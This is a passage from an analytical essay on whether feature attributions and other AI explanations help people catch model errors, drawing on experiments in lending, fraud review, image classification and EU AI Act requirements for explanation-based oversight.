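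A more accurate AI is harder to improve on. If it is right 60% of the time, *r* has to exceed 1.5*s*, but if it is right 95% of the time, *r* has to exceed 19*s*.

An explanation can also change *r* and *s* together. Suppose it makes the AI more convincing, so that *r* falls from 50% to 30% and *s* from 10% to 5%. Accuracy stays at 82%. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show no effect, although people now accept 70% of the AI's errors instead of 50%.

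The choice of comparison also matters. A person with an AI and an explanation may do better than a person alone simply because the AI is good. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues criticise a well-known study of five anaesthetists for this reason. The anaesthetists got better at spotting the risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model with SHAP explanations, but nobody tested them with the model's predictions alone.

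### What an attribution would have to reveal

A faithful attribution describes the model equally well whether the model is right or wrong. Two loan applicants with the same debt, missed payments, income and credit history get the same score of 49 and the same four bars, even if only one of them would repay. An officer who understands the bars perfectly knows why the model recommended rejection, but not whether the recommendation was a mistake.

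The attribution can raise *r* if the officer combines it with other knowledge. For example, the officer may know that £14,000 of the applicant's debt is a short-term loan that a house sale will pay off next week. The bar of −14 shows that this matters, because without that debt the score would be 63 and the model would recommend lending. An attribution can also show that the model relied on something the reader recognises as a bad reason, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray.

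Spotting the AI's bad reasons does not always improve decisions, however, because the AI can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and its reasons look odd for 30% of its errors and 5% of its correct answers. Someone who overrides the AI whenever its reasons look odd raises accuracy to 82%. If the reasons look odd for 10% of the correct answers instead of 5%, overriding lowers accuracy to 78%.

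### How much an explanation could help at best

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove more generally that an attribution cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the input and the AI's prediction, and knows how often each combination of the two goes with each outcome. Software computes the attribution from the same input and prediction, so the attribution adds no information.

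Explanations can still help real people, who overlook things and don't know how much weight each fact deserves. The proof shows that an explanation can only help them use information they already have but would otherwise miss or misjudge.

Guo and colleagues use the ideal decision-maker to calculate an upper limit on the benefit. Suppose 60% of applicants would repay, and the best possible use of the application form would lead to the right decision 85% of the time. Lending to everyone is right 60% of the time, so using the form can raise accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. If loan officers with an AI already decide correctly 83% of the time, explaining the AI can add at most 2 points, and an experiment that finds no benefit is weak evidence about the explanation's quality. The limit is higher if officers know relevant facts that are not on the form.

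They applied this approach to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, a task they did poorly without help. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the benefit therefore seems not to have depended on information about the model. The highlighting may have made people read more carefully.

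### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

In the other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so both *r* and *s* fell.

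For the beer and book reviews, Guo and colleagues estimate that four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, compared with showing the AI's answer and its confidence. None of the eight confidence intervals extends above a gain of 2 points. This rules out all but a slight benefit, so it is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small study. Guo and colleagues also found that the explanations contained little useful information that people's own decisions did not already reflect, so checking for such information before the experiment could have predicted the result.

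Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a proxy task, in which people predicted the AI's answer, carry over to tasks in which people make decisions themselves with the AI's help. For decisions about nutrition, they did not. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict their performance either. This is the most direct evidence against treating forward simulation as a substitute for joint decisions, though it comes from one subject area.

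*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people's decisions with no AI, with predictions alone, and with both predictions and explanations. As in other experiments, predictions tended to improve decisions, but adding explanations brought no specific further gain.

Explaining predictions in fluent prose does not seem to improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people on Prolific predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, supplied predictions and wrote explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups and a group that saw only the prediction (*p*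 = 0.44). Explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

### Loans and job applicants

Recent experiments on loans and hiring are closer to the bank's problem. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, each participant decided on eight loan applications. Some participants had no AI, some saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. People with SHAP attributions had somewhat higher odds of deciding correctly, but the result (*p* = 0.035) missed the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01, and pairwise comparisons found no significant differences between groups.

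The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. When confidence was high, the odds that people followed the AI were about 3.4 times as high as when it was low.

Participants also had a misleading idea of how often to override the AI. The screen showed 83%, the AI's accuracy on the full set of test cases, but the AI was right in only about 63% of the cases they saw. At 83% accuracy, overriding helps only if *r* exceeds 4.9*s*, but at 63% the threshold drops to 1.7*s*, so a person who reasoned correctly from the displayed figure would have trusted the AI too much.

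Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from this loan study with data from a study of hiring decisions, for a total of 242 people. They compared attributions for single cases with summaries of the model, such as rules. When the AI was right, the odds that people decided correctly were 1.46 times as high with attributions, which means attributions lowered *s*, as defined above.

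Whether this was a net gain also depends on *r*, for which the evidence is thin. Cau and Spano analysed only 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Attributions seemed to reduce overreliance among people who do not especially enjoy effortful thinking and to increase it among those who do. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.041), and the percentages in the paper's text do not match its regression table, so we can use at most the direction of the effect. The study also did not compare attributions with no explanation, so they may have been better than the summaries but no better than showing nothing.

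### Five seconds on an explanation

Explanations may have weak effects partly because people don't read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 Prolific participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Three of the four groups also saw which features had most influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

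People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an attention test in one explanation by telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden one.

Carelessness does not fully explain this. People were about as accurate as those in an earlier laboratory study, and those who decided fastest did no worse than others. In the case with the hidden test, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed.

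Skipping the explanation in such cases saves time, but people then won't use an attribution to catch an error that they and the AI both made. In a bank, those could be the most important errors to catch, for example if the model has the same bias as the loan officer.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the 73% the AI was designed to achieve alone. The explanations that took longest to read were the most persuasive. Compared with no explanation, bar charts multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and text by 6.5. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

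These results come from an exploratory analysis, and the comparison of right and wrong switches within small groups is only descriptive. The results still suggest that making people read explanations more carefully would not be enough to improve their decisions and might just persuade them more often.

### Random numbers as a control

In the Airbnb study by Dinu and colleagues, which used random importance numbers as a placebo, people decided which of two models to trust rather than whether to accept a recommendation. They chose the model they thought would be more accurate in New York. The right choice was the model trained on New York listings; the other was trained on Los Angeles listings.

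The table shows the share of correct choices. Ridge and lasso are simple linear models that displayed their own weights.

| Explanation | Models with 19 features | Models with 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, people who saw SHAP values beat guessing by almost 20 points, but people who saw random numbers also beat guessing by 10, so the information in SHAP accounts for only about half of the apparent gain. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people picked the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them, which gave the right answer in six of the ten examples. With 19 features, this shortcut worked in five of the ten examples, and SHAP was only 3 points better than random numbers.

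Informative explanations sometimes help people more than placebos do. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. During practice, some received informative explanations, some received placebo explanations that added nothing, and some received none. In a later test without help, the informative group made smaller errors than the placebo group, which did no better than the group without explanations. Yet the informative and placebo groups were equally satisfied with their explanations.

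The researchers wrote the informative explanations in this experiment by hand, and these explanations taught people about pensions. An attribution instead describes a model, so it helps with the decision only if the reader can connect the model's reasons to the real outcome.

### Fraud analysts, twice

Two studies of online fraud show how much the result can depend on the set-up. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), by Jesus and colleagues, tested three attribution methods with three professional analysts: LIME, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. The analysts reviewed real transactions with their company's model, and accuracy rose significantly with explanations.

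Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, repeated it with the same three analysts and new transactions. They made it more like the analysts' ordinary work:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy and similar rates | Revenue lost through mistakes, and time |
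| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
| Transactions per condition | 200 to 300 | 500 |

This time the explanations did not help. The next table gives the second study's main results, with revenue lost shown as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per transaction | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
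| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and model's score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

None of the real explanations significantly changed revenue, accuracy or the share of fraud caught, compared with the model's score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds per transaction. Analysts still felt more confident in their decisions with real explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar rise in confidence without a reliable rise in accuracy when they audited eight versions of SHAP.

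Accuracy is a poor measure of success in this work. Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But Amarasinghe and colleagues estimate that approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, while blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. If all orders were worth the same, someone who approved every order would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, clearly more than the analysts did.

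The share of fraud in the sample can also reverse a result. Suppose an explanation makes analysts stricter, so that they block 10 percentage points more of the fraudulent orders and 5 points more of the legitimate ones. Their accuracy rises by 2.5 points if 50% of the orders in the sample are fraudulent, but falls by almost 3 points if only 15% are.

Amarasinghe and colleagues introduced all the changes at once, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. Their results on correctness are also imprecise. With about 75 frauds in each condition, the share caught had to differ by about 16 percentage points to be significant, so the real explanations could have done considerable harm or some good. The analysts saw the conditions in sequence, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. By then they may have learned to ignore the explanations, which could explain why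 random features slowed them less. The study's firmest result is that two common methods slowed these analysts and brought no detectable benefit.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

In a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (pooled effect size, Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Combining them helped when people alone did better than the AI and hurt when the AI alone did better. About half of the results came from experiments with explanations, which according to Guo and colleagues did not significantly improve decisions.

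The same three researchers later used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all of which used generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They report 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

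Unlike the earlier analysis, this one found that people gained more from the AI when it gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). But the gain is measured against people working without AI. The comparison is also between different experiments, and the quality of the AI may have differed between them. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of features they tested. Generative AI also usually explains its output in text, so the result is only weak evidence about feature attributions.

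*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) makes the more relevant comparison, between AI with explanations and AI alone. People performed clearly better using AI with explanations than with no support, but only slightly better than with AI alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average benefit of explanations is therefore probably small, though they could still help substantially in some settings and do harm in others.

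### Where explanations helped

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts received either an AI's answers alone or its answers with heatmaps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them.

Heatmaps are well suited to finding defects in product photographs, because an inspector can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect. A loan officer can't tell whether someone will repay just by looking at their debt.

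However, a fivefold drop in errors does not require people to catch more of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and inspectors override half of its errors (*r*) and 8% of its correct answers (*s*). They are then wrong in 8.8% of cases. If a heatmap reduces *s* to 0.8%, they are wrong in 1.8% of cases, even though *r* has not changed. This would be valuable in a factory, but the inspectors would be no better at overseeing the AI.

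Vasconcelos and colleagues report five studies of overreliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In the last study, according to *WebXAII* (2025), participants could choose whether to see explanations, and their choice affected both the difficulty of the task and the reward for a correct answer. This design is based on the idea that people check the AI when doing so is worth the effort. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking easier, but a faithful attribution that is laborious to check may not reduce it.

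People who believe faithfulness matters can also reply that few studies of joint decisions controlled any property of the explanations. Most compared ready-made methods with each other or with no explanation. Their results show that these methods seldom help, but a more faithful method might. The bird and building experiments of Morrison, Spitzer and their colleagues controlled whether explanations were correct about the bird or building, but not whether they were correct about the model.

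I think this reply only partly succeeds. Random features contain no information about the model, so they are about as unfaithful as an explanation can be, yet the fraud analysts did no detectably worse with them than with TreeSHAP. If faithfulness had a large effect on such decisions, replacing real attributions with random ones should have made the decisions noticeably worse. But the study had only three analysts and a fixed order of conditions, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

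### An experiment that could decide it

A better test would control faithfulness directly, as Baer and colleagues did with their curves, but have people make joint decisions with an AI that is sometimes wrong. Everyone would see the AI's answer: one group with nothing else, one with a placebo, and the others with attributions at different levels of faithfulness.

Some of the AI's errors should come from a bad rule that participants know enough to recognise, and others from facts missing from the input. A faithful attribution could expose the first kind of error but not the second. Before the main experiment, the researchers should test people without explanations and calculate the ceiling described by Guo and colleagues, to check there is room for improvement.

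Participants would also need practice with feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies in the 2024 meta-analysis's data that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. The fraud analysts said the experiment lacked continuing feedback, an important part of their real work.

The researchers would report *r* and *s* separately, and afterwards ask the same people to predict the AI's answers to new cases. Measuring *r* takes many participants because the AI is wrong in only a minority of cases. If each person judges 40 cases, the AI is wrong in 8 of them, and people's true values of *r* have a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-sided test needs a little over 100 people per group to detect a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% power.

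If more faithful attributions raised *r* without raising *s* much, and the people who predicted the AI best also caught its errors best, then the improvement would probably come from understanding the AI. If more faithful attributions improved people's predictions of the AI but left *r* unchanged, good forward simulation results would give no reason to expect better decisions. If *r* and *s* fell by similar amounts whether the attributions were faithful or random, the explanations would mainly be persuading people to agree with the AI.

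## What the results mean for oversight that relies on explanations

In explanation-based oversight, a person reads explanations of an AI system's outputs to catch wrong outputs, improper reasons or defective models. Each of these problems requires different evidence.

| What the reviewer tries to catch | Example | Closest experimental task |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong output | The model rejects an applicant who would repay | Joint decision |
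| An improper reason | The model lowers a score because of gender | Forbidden-feature task |
| A defective model | The model recognises pneumonia by a label on the X-ray | Deciding whether to recommend a model |

A reviewer can do one of these three jobs well and another badly, since a model may reach the right answer for an improper reason. Much of the evidence in favour of attributions comes from forward simulation, which does not closely resemble any of the three.

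### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include models that score people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" (RGPD, *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*). Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the systems effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output correctly and override it.

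Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). Under the Act's preamble, the explanation should give them a basis for exercising their rights (reproduced by Springlex).

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law. The site's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation, but that date may not reflect the postponement.

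None of the three articles sets a standard for the faithfulness, sparsity or robustness of an explanation. In Article 13, "correct" and "concise" describe the instructions for use, not the faithfulness and sparsity of explanations. Providers may well use attributions to comply, and aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the practices that help. But the Act's aim is that people can interpret the output and oversee the system, and a high faithfulness score would not show that they can.

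### Would people notice a defective model?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the breeds the model named and a heatmap for each picture. They then said, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model worked normally and the others had deliberate defects. The table gives the median ratings for three of the models.

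| Model | Gradient heatmaps | SmoothGrad heatmaps | Integrated Gradients heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on a spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from mislabelled images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the model trained on mislabelled images mostly because it named the wrong breeds. They also relied on the predicted breeds to reject a model whose top layer had random weights and a model tested on breeds it had never learned. An overseer wouldn't need heatmaps to find these defects.

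The model that relied on the background is a better test of explanations, because it can name the right breed for the wrong reason. Most participants reported that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. With two of the three methods, the median rating was two points lower than for the normal model, so the heatmaps may have helped. But everyone in the experiment saw heatmaps, so we don't know how people would have rated this model without them. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may have relied on the predictions because they already knew about dogs.

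A later experiment included a group without explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned some participants that a model might rely on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training images, scores from TCAV (which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes) or only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings on the same five-point scale:

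| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, and only with a warning. TCAV requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance, so it can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

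Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective when people did not know about the cue, but the ratings suggest a weak effect. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, whereas people who saw only predictions rated it at least as highly. However, the heatmap group's median rating for the spurious model was 3, the middle of the scale, and a company might well sell a model its testers were undecided about.

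### Highlighting a cue the model does not use

Heatmaps may also lead reviewers to reject sound models. In tests without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to images and scored how closely each heatmap matched one that marked only the tag. For models that estimated age from hand X-rays, gradient heatmaps scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. For models that identified dog breeds, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the match was slightly closer when the model ignored the tag.

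Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this more systematically with models that told cats from dogs. They trained some models on pictures with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some on pictures with a watermark on half of each, and some on pictures without watermarks. The first group learned to use the watermark. When the watermark was no longer more common on dogs than on cats, the probability that these models scored a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

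The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was visible, however the model had been trained. Visibility explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance. Among models trained with watermarks, whether the watermark was associated with dogs explained at most 3%. Inverting the numbers that encode brightness, which leaves the picture unchanged, removed or reversed the extra emphasis for three of the five methods.

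Some of this highlighting of watermarks may have been faithful. Models trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks affected their output. But models trained with watermarks on half of each class were about equally accurate with and without them, and their heatmaps still highlighted the watermarks. A reviewer who saw such a heatmap could easily mistake a sound model for one that uses watermarks as a shortcut to identify the class.

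Reviewers can also miss a cue that a model relies on, because a heatmap can only mark what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out this limit in methods that analyse only the test image. For example, a reviewer who checked only X-rays without hospital tags could miss a model's reliance on those tags.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations computationally, so it can help show whether they contain this information, but not whether people would notice it.

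Adebayo and colleagues still consider attributions useful for confirming that a model relies on a visible cue the reviewer already suspects. To do this, the reviewer has to choose images that contain the cue and generate attributions for the class associated with it. Clark and colleagues' results weaken the case for even this use, since the watermark would also stand out if the model ignored it. Removing the watermark and checking whether the output changes is a more direct test.

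### Reading more into a bar than it shows

A reviewer can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate attribution. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 Prolific participants four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to make every explanation perfectly faithful.

One explanation was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance. When participants could check a statement against the chart, such as that glucose was the most important feature, 68% judged it correctly. They did much worse with statements that the chart could neither confirm nor rule out, such as that a higher body mass index (BMI) would raise the predicted risk. The bars showed how much BMI mattered, but not whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk. With counterfactual explanations,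 39% recognised when they could not tell whether a statement was true, and significantly fewer did with the bar chart. Those who misread the bars were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell.

Some participants may have answered from general knowledge, since most people have heard that a high BMI is unhealthy. This would still be a problem for oversight, because a reviewer who did the same would assume the model follows a sensible rule when it might not.

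Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found similar mistakes with attributions for single decisions about credit limits. One of the nine people they interviewed reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and should be increased. In the loan example, this reasoning would lead the applicant whose debt contributed −14 points to borrow more. Showing interviewees several kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes, and some took the extra explanations as confirmation.

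The researchers then recruited 320 people for an online experiment and analysed data from 316, about half of whom saw attributions. Some practised with a chatbot that pointed out when the attribution could not answer their question, and others with one that also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Nobody had a chatbot during the test, and participants could always answer "cannot tell from this explanation".

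| Help during practice | Correct when the attribution had the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot also supplies another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The guidance clearly helped. People improved on the six questions where "cannot tell" was the right answer and also on the other four, so they were not just choosing "cannot tell" more often. People with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for part of the gain.

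Even with the most help, people failed to recognise about a third of the questions that the attribution could not answer. The test came soon after practice and measured only what people understood from the explanation. It does not show whether the training would help a reviewer catch more errors or improper reasons.

### When violations are rare

In one experiment, people using faithful attributions were good at finding forbidden features, but violations may be much rarer in practice than in a test. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 decisions use a forbidden feature. A reviewer reads the attribution for every decision, catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 20% of the other decisions.

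| | Uses the feature | Does not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Cleared | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flags 45 violations and 190 proper decisions, so only 19% of the flags are correct. In a test with equal numbers of violations and proper decisions, 82% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct, and their accuracy would be 85%. At the bank their accuracy is 80.5%, lower than the 95% they could achieve by clearing every decision, even though they would then catch no violations.

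Accuracy on a balanced test does not carry over to the bank, because the test gives violations and proper decisions equal weight. At the bank, 19 in 20 decisions are proper, so the false-alarm rate matters much more. Catching every violation would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 19% to 21%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 49%.

Experimenters have good reason to make half their test cases violations, since measuring how often people catch rare violations would take a very large number of questions. If they report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, a bank can combine them with its own estimate of how common violations are. Both rates may still change at work, because a reviewer who sees one violation in 20 files may read less carefully than a study participant who sees one in two.

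Even when individual flags are unreliable, their total can help show that a model is defective. If the bank's model never used the forbidden feature, the same reviewer would flag about 200 of 1,000 decisions, with a standard deviation of about 13, so 235 flags would be suspicious. A sample of 100 would be too small, because the reviewer would flag an average of 20 decisions from the sound model and 23.5 from the defective one, with a standard deviation of about 4. The bank would also need to know the reviewer's false-alarm rate, which it could estimate by mixing in decisions that it knows to be proper.

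### Explanations written by language models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' written explanations of their answers help an observer predict what the models will do. It covered 18 models, which newer ones have since replaced. The observers were five other language models, not people. They saw a model's answer to one question, for example about a patient's risk of heart disease, and predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, a task called counterfactual simulation. Explanations gave 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in these predictions, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped almost as much, so most of the benefit did not depend on a model's special knowledge of itself. People who predict a model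 better do not necessarily catch more of its mistakes. Mayne and colleagues caution that their results are averages from settings where the models had no clear incentive to mislead, but oversight also has to work when models have one.

### Whether to keep attributions in oversight

Attributions are most worth keeping when they help people decide what to investigate. An applicant who learns that missed payments lowered their score by 6 points can check whether the bank's record of those payments is right, without understanding the rest of the model.

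Attributions can also help people find defects when software compares many of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes early audits in which software grouped similar heatmaps and people then inspected the groups. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), such grouping can reveal strategies that would be hard or impossible to detect by examining heatmaps individually. Grouping can also use attributions from the model's deeper layers, which separate concepts that overlap in the picture, such as background texture and an overall colour tint. People would still have to confirm what they find, since a group of heatmaps may share a conspicuous object that the model does not use.

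Reviewers who rely on attributions may take a normal-looking one as evidence that nothing is wrong. Attributions have rarely helped people tell which recommendations to override, and they can raise confidence without raising accuracy. A bank that counted reading attributions as a safeguard might therefore cut back on checks that work better, such as comparing past recommendations with what borrowers did.

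The bank can sometimes check the model more directly. To test whether scores depend on recorded gender, it can switch that entry in each application, run the model again and see which scores change. Nobody has to interpret a bar on a chart, and the test raises no false alarms about whether a score responds to that entry. But someone has to choose which feature to test, and an attribution might be what first draws attention to a feature such as postcode. The test also requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant doesn't have. The bank's explanation may be the applicant's only evidence, so an omission or a misreading is harder to discover.
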